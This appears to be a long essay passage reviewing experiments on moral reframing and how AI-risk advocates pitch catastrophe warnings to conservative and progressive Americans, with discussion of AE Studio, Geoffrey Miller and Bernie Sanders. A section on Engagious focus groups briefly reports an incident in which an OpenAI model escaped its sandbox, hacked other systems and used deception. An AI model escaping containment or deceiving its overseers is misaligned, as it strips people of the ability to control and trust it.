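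### Asking before arguing

The simplest way to avoid guessing an audience's values wrongly is to ask. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) reports a preregistered field experiment that tested this with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which supports abortion rights. Fifty-two canvassers talked to 1,034 voters, listened for the moral values each voter expressed, and fitted their appeal to those values. A voter who talked about fairness, for example, might hear that it is only fair to support women in their decisions.

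WABE's *A new way to talk about abortion?*, a report on the group's canvassing in Maine, describes canvassers who listen without judging and tell a story about their own abortion or that of a friend or relative. Kalla says in the report that the effects seem similar whoever the story is about.

The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed attitudes to abortion policy. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations had found no effect on abortion attitudes. Fitting the appeal to the voter may explain the difference, but so may other differences between the two campaigns. The method also takes a lot of labor. Each canvasser reached about 20 voters in the experiment and needed training first.

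In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues tried to automate the process. In November 2024 they recruited American adults online, gave them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and randomly assigned 2,877 of them to a chatbot conversation about transgender rights or to no conversation. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to act as an expert persuader, to find common ground instead of arguing, and to appeal to the participant's strongest moral foundation. It told people who put care first about the suffering that discrimination causes, and people who put authority first about medical associations' guidelines. Each conversation lasted about six exchanges.

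The researchers measured participants' support straight afterwards and a week later. The table gives their most heavily adjusted estimates, with 95 per cent intervals, of the difference in support between people who talked to the chatbot and people who didn't.

| Outcome | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.7) |
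| Support for transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (standard deviations) | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

None of the three effects was statistically significant after a week. The effect on willingness to act had almost disappeared, and the effect on warmth had fallen by more than half. The estimated effect on support for rights had not changed, but it lost significance because only 1,155 people came back, which widened the interval. People may therefore keep an opinion after their enthusiasm fades, though this sample is too small to confirm that.

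Uneven dropout was also a problem. About 12 per cent of people in the chatbot group left before the first measurement, compared with 1.5 per cent of the others, and people who disliked the conversation were presumably among the most likely to leave. Crabtree and colleagues reweighted the data in several ways to correct for this, and the immediate effects remained.

The more serious gap for moral reframing is that no participants talked to a chatbot that used values that didn't match theirs, or no particular values, so any friendly conversation on the subject might have had the same effect. To address this, the researchers rated how closely each transcript matched the participant's moral foundations, and found that closer matches went with larger immediate effects. They call this suggestive, which seems right, because the chatbot adapted to what people said and sympathetic participants may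 have made matching easier.

One of the published sample exchanges shows how much a questionnaire can miss about a person's values. A participant in the purity category wrote that they believed in traditional values and natural roles. The chatbot replied that some people see transgender individuals as part of a natural diversity within a divine order. The reply appealed to the right foundation, but the participant apparently thought that nature and tradition supported the opposite view. A foundation is a broad category of concern, so two people who both value purity can disagree completely about what is pure.

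A conversation gets closer to a person's considered values than any questionnaire can, because the person can hear how a speaker interprets their principle and object. Crabtree and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which canvassers asked voters to reflect on their own experiences and values. These short doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Reflection may explain why that effect lasted longer than the chatbot's, but a canvasser at the door differs from a chatbot in many other ways.

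### Teaching people to judge others' values

Most speakers cannot interview their audience, so it would help if they could learn to infer its values. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, tested Perspectives, an online course in which students complete several half-hour modules on moral foundations, intellectual humility and handling disagreement. Welker and Duong work at the Constructive Dialogue Institute, which made the course.

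The researchers then gave students a six-question quiz. Each question named an issue, such as police funding or universal health care, and asked which argument would best persuade a liberal or a conservative. In the first study, which assigned whole classes at random, the 137 students who had taken the course got 61 per cent right, while the 183 still waiting to take it got 49 per cent. In the second, 300 students' average score rose from 3.36 correct answers to 4.07 over a semester. That study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice.

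Students clearly learn something from the course, but the quiz tests whether they remember the group averages, not whether the argument they choose would persuade any actual conservative. The researchers based the correct answers on the lesson itself, so the right choice for a conservative was always an argument worded in terms of loyalty or purity, and for a liberal it was one about care or equality. If most conservatives put care first, a student could raise their score while getting worse at judging what would persuade the person they are talking to.

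The students who cared most about purity themselves also did worse on the quiz, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In the second study, Republicans averaged 2.50 correct answers at the start and Democrats 3.47. Selterman and colleagues suggest that people who care a lot about purity may be defensive, and that people who care a lot about others try harder to understand them. Another explanation is that some conservatives didn't think the answer key described them accurately. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, since only about 36 of the 300 students were Republicans and the quiz also asked about liberals.

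The paper cites an earlier survey in which highly educated Americans were the least accurate at estimating what other people think, because they relied too much on political stereotypes. Philosophers and engineers who warn about AI may make the same mistake.

### Choosing values for an AI warning

An advocate who has read that conservatives value purity might warn a conservative audience that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a plague on the body of mankind. If Reinero and colleagues are right, most of that audience would put care first, so a warning that it could kill their children would match their values better. That warning would also be closer to the advocate's own reasons, which the stereotype led the advocate to set aside.

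The purity sentence also misdescribes the audience by implying that these listeners think about technology in terms of contamination, when many of them don't. Those who don't may notice and conclude that the speaker has a low or lazy opinion of conservatives. Those who do would notice nothing wrong, so an advocate could get a warm response from part of the room without realizing that the sentence had put off the rest.

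If conservatives do see vulnerability as more universal, care may suit warnings about human extinction especially well, because extinction would kill the powerful along with the poor. A warning that AI will mostly hurt marginalised groups fits the liberal view of vulnerability better. But the studies of personal rankings described here dealt with climate change and transgender rights, and a person who puts care first on climate change may put another value first on AI.

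Religious audiences are even harder to judge from averages. Butterfill's notes cite a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues, who found that the questionnaire's purity questions don't work the same way for religious and non-religious people. A high purity score in a congregation may partly reflect religious belief rather than a general readiness to see things as contaminated. An advocate who wants to know what a congregation holds sacred would learn more from its members than from its average score.

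A speaker at a church supper or town meeting can ask people what worries them about AI before making an argument, roughly as Kalla's canvassers did. A newspaper writer can't, but could survey a sample of the intended readers beforehand, or appeal to several values that most of them are likely to share, such as care for children and the belief that it is unfair to impose a gamble nobody agreed to. Neither method identifies each reader's values, but both are better than inferring them from how people vote.

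Considered values are the hardest to identify on this subject, because many people have never thought about superintelligence. Voters usually have some idea of how their principles bear on abortion, but a religious believer may have no view yet on whether a superhuman mind would violate anything sacred. If an advocate says it would and the believer agrees, the advocate may have created that conviction rather than appealed to an existing one. Asking the believer, and leaving time for an answer the advocate doesn't want, is a better way to find out.

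## Tests of value-matched messages about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the moral value behind a warning of AI catastrophe to test whether the warning works best on people who hold that value. The closest experiments concern medical AI, crime surveillance and hiring software, and none found that matching a listener's values helped. Campaigners have tested warnings about AI catastrophe, but with methods that can't isolate the effect of a moral value.

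### Persuading conservatives to accept medical AI

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to make people less wary of AI. They thought driverless cars and automated diagnosis could save lives, and worried that conservatives would reject them. In their first experiment, with 400 people, more socially conservative participants felt less comfortable relying on AI for either task. The relationship was weak, with each standard deviation increase in conservatism associated with 0.13 standard deviations less comfort for diagnosis and 0.19 less for driving. Conservatives also saw these uses as riskier, which statistically accounted for most of the difference in comfort.

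The pair doubted that they could talk conservatives out of seeing AI as risky, so they tried moral reframing. They gave each of 400 Americans one of two articles of about 200 words supporting AI in health care. In the purity article, they argued that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, and in the fairness article, that it would give people more equal access to good care. They then ran another experiment on conservatives only, using a text of about 150 words that combined purity, tradition and loyalty. The text presented technological innovation as the American way and keeping Americans healthy as a patriotic duty. The table shows average support for medical AI after the researchers dropped people who had rushed through the survey.

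| Readers | Conservative values | Liberal values |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, first test (about 54) | 6.76 | 6.51 |
| Liberals, first test (about 250) | 7.07 | 7.90 |
| Conservatives, second test (188) | 6.23 | 6.26 |

The only significant difference was among liberals, who supported medical AI less after reading the purity article than after reading the fairness one. Among people who read the purity article, conservatism no longer predicted opposition, because liberals had become less supportive. A message that narrows the gap between two groups may therefore have lowered support in one rather than raised it in the other.

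The first test had so few conservatives that it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The second, with about 94 readers per text, is more informative. Its 95 per cent interval extends roughly 0.3 standard deviations either side of zero, which excludes a large benefit but not the gain of a few percentage points that the better studies on other issues suggest. Neither test included a neutral text, so both articles may have raised support equally, or neither may have raised it.

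The articles may have failed because they didn't address what bothered conservatives. Telling people that keeping Americans healthy is patriotic does not ease their worry that a machine will misdiagnose them. In the second test, readers of the two texts saw about the same risk in the technology and trusted it about equally. Castelo and Ward suggest that a trusted conservative source might have done better than university researchers running an online survey. They also note that conservatives may distrust the companies that make AI more than the technology itself.

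A warning is easier to convey in this respect, because it agrees with a listener who already finds AI risky. Castelo and Ward also asked about narrow systems and explicitly excluded AI with human-like abilities in every area. AI in 2021 was far weaker than it is now, and both reframing tests concerned its use in health care, not the danger of losing control of it.

Conservatives may no longer be more worried about AI than liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023, compared with 61 per cent and 44 per cent in 2026. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, found similar levels of perceived risk from AI in general among Republicans (84.2 per cent), Democrats (85.2) and independents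 (86.8). Advocates who warn about extinction therefore have more people left to persuade on the right, and there is little direct evidence about how to persuade them.

### Arguing against surveillance and hiring algorithms

A second set of experiments is more relevant to warnings because it tested messages against a technology. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with Americans, one on crime-surveillance technology and two on hiring algorithms. Some participants read only a neutral description of the technology. Others read the same description, then an argument against the technology with a factual example.

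The moral arguments used words such as "harm", "misuse" and "bias", or described the technology as an intrusion on liberty. The nonmoral argument was that the technology was expensive and inefficient. The researchers measured support for the technology and moral conviction, which is how far people based their position on their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. The table gives the effects relative to the neutral description, in standard deviations.

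| Experiment | Argument | Shift against the technology | Change in moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2,151 people | Harm | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| Surveillance, 2,151 people | Liberty | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| Surveillance, 2,151 people | Cost | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Hiring, 1,590 people | Harm and fairness | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| Hiring, 1,590 people | Cost | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring, 1,015 people | Harm and fairness | 0.78 | +0.55 |
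| Hiring, 1,015 people | Cost | 0.67 | −0.20 |

All the arguments worked, but the moral ones worked little or no better than the one about money. The effects were much larger than those of most climate messages, probably because few people had a settled opinion about hiring software. Opinions about superintelligence may be as easy to change, though an opponent could then change them back just as easily.

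Kodapanakkal and colleagues designed the surveillance experiment to test value matching, but found no evidence of a matching effect. This is the result that matters most for moral reframing, and they report it in a footnote. A week before showing people the arguments, they asked how far each person's attitude rested on particular moral concerns. They preregistered the prediction that the harm argument would work best on people concerned about harm, and the liberty argument on people concerned about liberty. They recruited enough participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a matching effect of 0.18 standard deviations.

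This is the best direct test of value matching on a technology like AI, because it had a large sample, a neutral comparison and a measure of each person's own concerns. It doesn't cover the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), so it can't show whether messages based on them would have worked on the people who care most about them.

In the last experiment, the moral argument also affected how participants judged two candidates for mayor. Both candidates agreed with them about the algorithm, but only one was willing to negotiate. Readers of the moral argument supported the uncompromising candidate 0.22 standard deviations more than readers of the neutral description did. Support for the candidate who would negotiate did not differ significantly between readers of the moral argument and readers of the cost argument.

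The researchers then paired participants with someone on the opposite side in a game with real money. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and the two reached a deal only if their choices matched. Readers of the moral argument chose policies that gave their opponent 0.16 standard deviations less. Readers of the cost argument behaved much like the neutral group. The effects are small and didn't appear on every measure, but the game suggests they extend beyond what people say about themselves.

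Whether this is a drawback depends on the advocate's goal. An advocate organising a mass campaign for a ban may welcome supporters who won't bargain, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues mention evidence that moral conviction makes people more politically active. But supporters who can accept a deal would probably be more useful in negotiating safety tests with AI companies and legislators of both parties.

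Moral reframing could also change what people demand. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that could be lifted once certain conditions were met. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would oppose it even if it proved beneficial. A campaign that persuades people that building a superintelligence is simply wrong may recruit supporters who would refuse to lift the ban when its conditions were met.

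### Expert warnings and a real incident

Campaign consultants have tested messages about catastrophe more directly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The researchers can then see which sentence a particular audience reacted badly to and ask people about it.

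The script began with problems that people already notice, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then covered catastrophic risks, including AI that threatens humans without anyone directing it, and ended by proposing regulation. In the first round, it gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to take the catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

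Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the new narrative worked with men and women of both ideologies.

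This suggests that the conservatives in the first round doubted the facts more than they objected to the values. The new passage gave evidence that an AI system could get out of human control, which is relevant whatever a listener's morality, and didn't appeal to loyalty or purity. The memo doesn't explain why the executives had failed to convince conservatives. Distrust of technology companies could be part of it, although Musk was a prominent supporter of Donald Trump in 2024.

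We can't tell from the memo how much the incident changed opinions. Engagious gives no participant numbers or scores, and focus groups are usually small, often around ten people. There was no control group, and people in a group influence one another when they talk. The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Either change could have helped, and so could differences between the July and August participants.

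Of the lines tested, the "dehumanizing" line came closest to changing the value a message appealed to. It scored much better than the line it replaced, which had failed partly because AI users didn't think AI was making them dumber. It did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives, which suggests that language about human dignity isn't suited only to conservative audiences, at least for these groups.

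Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation by the end, but preferred specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, to "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men objected that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their objection came from loyalty to their country but was about how the policy would work, so changing the policy largely answered it, which more patriotic wording would not have done.

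### Changing the harm instead of the value

Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This fits the advice in an earlier paper by people who work on AI risk and political campaigning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that advocates should mobilize the public around harms people already recognize, because warnings about extinction have not mobilized them.

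The paper offers three psychological explanations for this. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The paper acknowledges that all three explanations come from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them on AI warnings.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare themes. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times on average, so the researchers could rank all 18 without asking anyone to sort the whole list.

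Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last. A message's theme mattered more than its rhetorical tactic, such as stating a risk directly or telling a story. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which the researchers attribute to a concern with security.

Forcing people to choose between messages makes differences easier to see, but it measures only relative appeal. A message can come last out of 18 and still persuade people, and the winner may not persuade anyone who disagreed beforehand. The test also relied on people's predictions about their own behaviour. The project's focus groups give reason to doubt those predictions, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought retraining was their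 own responsibility.

This kind of reframing changes the harm a message describes without specifying the moral value it appeals to. A message about children may appeal to care, and one about jobs may appeal to fairness, but the researchers didn't separate the effect of the harm from that of the value. Their ranking therefore isn't evidence for or against value matching. It does suggest that some audiences would rather hear about a different subject than the same one in their own moral language.

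Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda. They concede that a campaign based on this anger might achieve only age limits for chatbots.

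Even the full list would not satisfy people who want a prohibition, because testing a system before its release does little good if the danger arises while the company is still building it. An advocate who expects danger at that stage would have to return to arguments about catastrophe at some point, and supporters who joined out of concern about their children's chatbots might not follow.

Engagious's script tries to avoid this by using present harms to get audiences to listen, then moving on to catastrophe. The memo's account is encouraging, but nobody has compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment. Liberals' concern about AI ending humanity has also reportedly risen, so a ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date.

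### The missing experiment

Some recent studies come close to testing moral frames for AI. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, asked American voters whether they agreed with value-laden statements about AI. One of the two most popular statements described AI as undermining "our most cherished ideals". Only 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 per cent disagreed. Surveys like this can show which statements people already like, but not whether those statements would change anyone's mind.

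Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured changes of mind in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In late 2024 they randomly assigned participants to a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, or to no statement. The statements differed in their economic outlook, and the experiment didn't compare moral values or mention extinction.

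The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and a balanced one raised it by 4.0. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who were initially positive about the technology, and the optimistic one had more effect on people who were initially negative. This is the opposite of what one would expect if messages had to agree with their audience to persuade, though matching people's expectations about AI isn't the same as matching their moral values.

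The experiment also shows the risk of measuring only what people say they will do. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3 per cent did so on the petition website. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition.

The closest design is *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered by the economist Siyu Wang. Participants reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 between four organisations. The trial varies how people think of themselves rather than the message they read, and its policy questions cover inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, not catastrophe.

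In a decisive experiment, every message would warn that a superintelligence nobody can control could kill everyone, and would ask for the same prohibition. One set of texts would base the case on care and another on loyalty. A third would use no moral language and make an engineer's argument that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, because the cost argument, also non-moral, did so well against hiring algorithms. A control group would read about something unrelated. Several writers would write the texts for each condition.

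The researchers would measure people's values at least a week earlier, using judgments about concrete cases as well as abstract statements, and would ignore party labels when deciding who counts as matched. Most people seem to put care first, so the researchers would have to screen a large pool to find enough who put loyalty first.

The experiment would also need to be very large. Wang calculates that 800 people in three groups give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.49 standard deviations between the effects on two kinds of participant. The sample needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.1 standard deviations, or roughly a few percentage points, would take 800 × (0.49 ÷ 0.1)², or about 19,000 people. That is 6,400 per group, and a fourth group would bring the total to nearly 26,000. The climate megastudy with 17 interventions had more participants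 than that, so a well-funded team could afford it.

If value matching works, the loyalty texts should have a larger effect on people who put loyalty first, and the care texts on people who put care first. If the engineer's argument were as effective as either kind of text, advocates might not need a moral appeal.

The researchers should measure a real action, such as a donation, and repeat the questions a month later. Half of the participants should also hear an opponent's case for building a superintelligence before China does. The survey could finish by asking whether people would still want the prohibition if scientists showed that a superintelligence could be controlled. The answers would show whether each message had won support for the advocate's demand or for a permanent ban.

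## The case made to conservatives and to progressives

Since late 2024, advocates have warned conservative and progressive Americans about AI in each group's own terms, and have asked them for very different things. Each appeal has three parts: the value it invokes, the factual claim that connects the value to AI, and the policy the speaker wants. A listener can share the value, believe the claim and still have no reason to support the policy.

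### American leadership without a slowdown

The company AE Studio researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the months before the 2024 presidential election, its team discussed AI risk with Republican lawmakers, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. After Trump won, they described their approach in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI catastrophe for years.

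The team thought this kind of outreach was neglected. Among the alignment researchers and effective altruists who answered a survey the team had run earlier that year, fewer than 2 per cent called themselves conservative. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI.) One reader put the ratio at about 35 progressives for every conservative. This was one company's survey, so the exact figures may be off, but if the imbalance is anywhere near that large, most people who warn about AI know conservative values only from the outside.

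The team appealed to two values, preservation and American leadership. They argued that conservatives want to keep what earlier generations built, so stopping AI from disempowering humanity is conservative "in the most fundamental sense". They also expected Trump to want to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a capable person. They argued that an AGI outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would.

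The AE Studio team wanted a joint public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and told conservatives that alignment "doesn't require slowing progress". That argument depends on the alignment tax, the speed or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. The team hoped the tax would be negative, so that aligned systems would also be more capable and a country that invested in alignment would pull ahead. In a footnote, they said they had first hesitated to recommend funding for neglected alignment research because AE Studio does such research.

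The team reported that technical facts did much to persuade lawmakers. Lawmakers became concerned when someone explained how little researchers understand about how AI models work inside, and then described security holes at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of their technology. This fits the Engagious focus groups, where an account of a real incident moved conservatives after expert opinion had failed to. The team's account is weak evidence, though, because the team was judging its own meetings.

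They also thought it helped that they were conservative-leaning themselves. They advised others to build relationships around shared values instead of "feigning allegiance", and wanted more genuine conservatives to do the explaining. A commenter who votes conservative agreed, but said that to many conservatives "alignment" sounds like alignment with the left-leaning companies that build the systems, which they see no reason to favour. Promising to preserve American values won't reassure listeners who suspect that someone else will choose those values.

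AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, later made the argument in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, in *How Trump can make AI safe*. He wrote that nobody knows how to keep the most powerful AI under human control, and that China has not made the investments in computing it would need to compete. Together, these claims are a reason to slow down, since a country well ahead of its rival has time to spare. Rosenblatt instead called for a Manhattan Project to advance both capabilities and alignment, along with deal-making between Trump and Xi Jinping. That December, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) again appealed to American strength, urging the Pentagon to demand AI that it could reliably steer towards American objectives.

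The weakest part of the case is the negative alignment tax, the claim that alignment work can improve a system's performance. A commenter on the original post distinguished a system's ability to behave as people want from its tendency to do so. Training that improves the ability also makes the system more useful, which explains why some alignment work has paid for itself. A system that could overpower people would surely be able to behave well, but the danger is that it wouldn't, and the commenter saw no reason why fixing that should improve performance. The commenter would bet at ten to one that Republicans would accept costly safety measures sooner than researchers would find free ones for systems that dangerous.

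Rosenblatt gave evidence for the negative tax a few months later, in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025). His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it mainly because it made the models better products. He also listed ten recent papers, including one in which models trained to criticise wrong solutions became better at mathematics than models trained to copy right ones. The papers show that safety techniques can improve performance, but most measure the accuracy or quality of answers, which is little evidence of whether a system more capable than its supervisors would obey them.

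### Miller's speech to national conservatives

*My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) is a speech in which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked conservatives for a global shutdown. The conference, held in Washington, had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff, and senators and senior officials were among the speakers. Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and said that superintelligence would ruin five things national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

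He discussed human survival only briefly, putting the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50 per cent and saying that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he raises the subject, because they find it too speculative or distant. He therefore spent the rest of the speech assuming that humanity survives, and described what he called the industry's best-case scenario. The audience had at least heard his own reason for concern before he turned to reasons meant to appeal to them.

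Miller's argument about work is the most developed. Economists often expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as earlier technologies did. Miller replies that AGI, by definition, could learn any job as well as a person can, including whatever new jobs appear, and that a superintelligence would learn them faster. Miller concludes that retraining would be useless, AI companies would earn all the income, and families would live on government payments for as long as the companies kept funding them. Miller estimates these payments at $20 trillion a year.

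He then presents this as a loss of things conservatives value. Husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and family members would no longer depend on one another. The underlying prediction isn't partisan, and a progressive who believed it should be just as alarmed. Elected conservatives were already making similar arguments. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, defended the "common man" against AI at the same conference, as his office reported in *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025).

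Miller also compared AI systems to immigrants who would take American jobs, never assimilate and multiply faster than any human population. He said officials who wanted stronger borders were neglecting digital borders. The comparison may have suited that audience, but it adds little to the argument. The systems would be a threat because they are numerous, capable and not human, and calling them migrants only transfers the audience's feelings about migrants to them. The comparison also makes the speech hard to share with anyone who thinks politicians already malign immigrants too much.

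He argued that superintelligent tutors would teach children the secular, leftist values of the companies that made them. He also predicted that young people used to a perfectly attentive AI partner would find no human good enough to marry, and he called superintelligence a false god. He concluded that governments should stop all development of superintelligence through strict regulations and treaties, and that the public should label it evil and ostracise anyone who tries to build it.

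Some listeners would reply that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. Miller answered that the two countries are "racing off a cliff". If superintelligence would ruin whoever built it, neither country could gain by building it, whatever the other did, so neither would be tempted to cheat on an agreement to stop. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would expect enormous power from building it in secret while its rival kept the agreement, and each side would have to fear that the other was doing so.

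Miller's answer on China therefore depends on the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence, which is part of the extinction argument he had set aside. The prospect of mass unemployment and AI spouses would not stop Beijing from wanting a superintelligence it could control. A listener who accepted only the arguments about work, marriage and education might reasonably decide that America should build a superintelligence first.

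### Sotala's objection

Miller had accused several groups of expecting superintelligence to be their god, among them rationalists, the community that formed around LessWrong. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, commented under Miller's post that he had expected to approve of an attempt to reach conservatives in their own language, but that much of the speech seemed to him to demonise anyone associated with building AI, "including much of the AI safety community itself". He thought listeners it persuaded would discount the people who had done the most work on the danger. Another commenter pointed out that many rationalists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the community, oppose building superintelligence under present conditions.

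Miller replied that regulation and treaties alone can't stop reckless AI development, and that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power" available. He thought technical safety research would not slow the companies down and often served them as public relations, and that many rationalists were naive about this. If he is right, a speech that spared safety researchers' reputations would have protected part of the problem. One reader defended him on different grounds, saying he had attacked the attempt to build superintelligence, not the safety community, and had made it easier for researchers such as Nate Soares to talk to conservatives.

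In the longer discussion under *My talk on AI risks*, Sotala said the stigma strategy might make sense but asked how it fitted with Miller's wish to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. Miller had described AI as something liberals would use against conservatives. Liberals might find that attractive, or support AI just because conservatives hated it.

Miller answered that he wanted arguments that would appeal about equally to people with different values. He talks to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and would talk to liberals about economic inequality, since superintelligence could create trillionaires while leaving everyone else unemployed. This describes moral reframing clearly but doesn't answer Sotala, because a speaker can talk about the dignity of work without calling AI developers leftists, globalists and apostates. The speech was partisan because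 Miller presented the developers as his audience's enemies, not because he appealed to a value his audience held.

A related weakness of the stigma strategy is that people tend to feel more ashamed when their own friends and colleagues disapprove than when outsiders do. If most AI developers are secular liberals, as Miller says, being condemned at a national conservative conference may not shame them much. A progressive speech condemning them would probably shame them more, but progressives are unlikely to join a campaign that also condemns progressives.

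### Sanders on jobs, billionaires and control

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argued that the left had largely refused to engage seriously with AI. The socialist magazine Jacobin had, however, run a cover story on extinction risk. When the story's writer announced it in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a reader on LessWrong praised it as the strongest argument "tailored to leftists" they had seen, but hoped that its frequent references to effective altruism wouldn't put people off.

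Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has since become the most prominent progressive to warn about AI catastrophe. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), he began with the people pushing the technology and asked who would benefit and who would get hurt. He named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel, and said they were investing to increase their own wealth and power at a time of record inequality.

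Sanders relied largely on the industry's own predictions for the factual claim. He quoted Musk's forecast that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He also cited a report he had released, which found that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. His evidence of harm so far was a Stanford study that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. That is worrying for people starting out, but it doesn't establish that losses will come anywhere near 100 million. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their products will do, a possibility Sanders raised only briefly.

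Sanders's next argument resembled Miller's. He said that work gives people meaning, makes them useful to their community and connects them to others, and he asked what would happen to them without it. He then talked about children who make friends with chatbots, and after that about catastrophe. He said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had told him there was a real chance of humans losing control, and that even the people who build the systems don't fully understand how they make decisions.

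Unlike AE Studio and Miller, Sanders did not have to translate the danger for an unfamiliar audience. As a progressive politician, he added a warning from researchers to his existing concerns. He connected the warning to those concerns by arguing that a few billionaires are racing ahead for power and profit while everyone else has no say. He also rejected the race with China, arguing that nobody should want to be first to eliminate millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. He asked for a moratorium on new AI data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

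Miller and Sanders make similar appeals. Miller's speech, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", and Sanders's Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, both raise concerns about work, human relationships and survival, and both focus mostly on harms short of extinction. Sanders listed harms to jobs, friendship, privacy, democracy and the environment before turning to the risk to the human race. Miller blames secular leftists, while Sanders blames billionaires, though some people belong to both groups.

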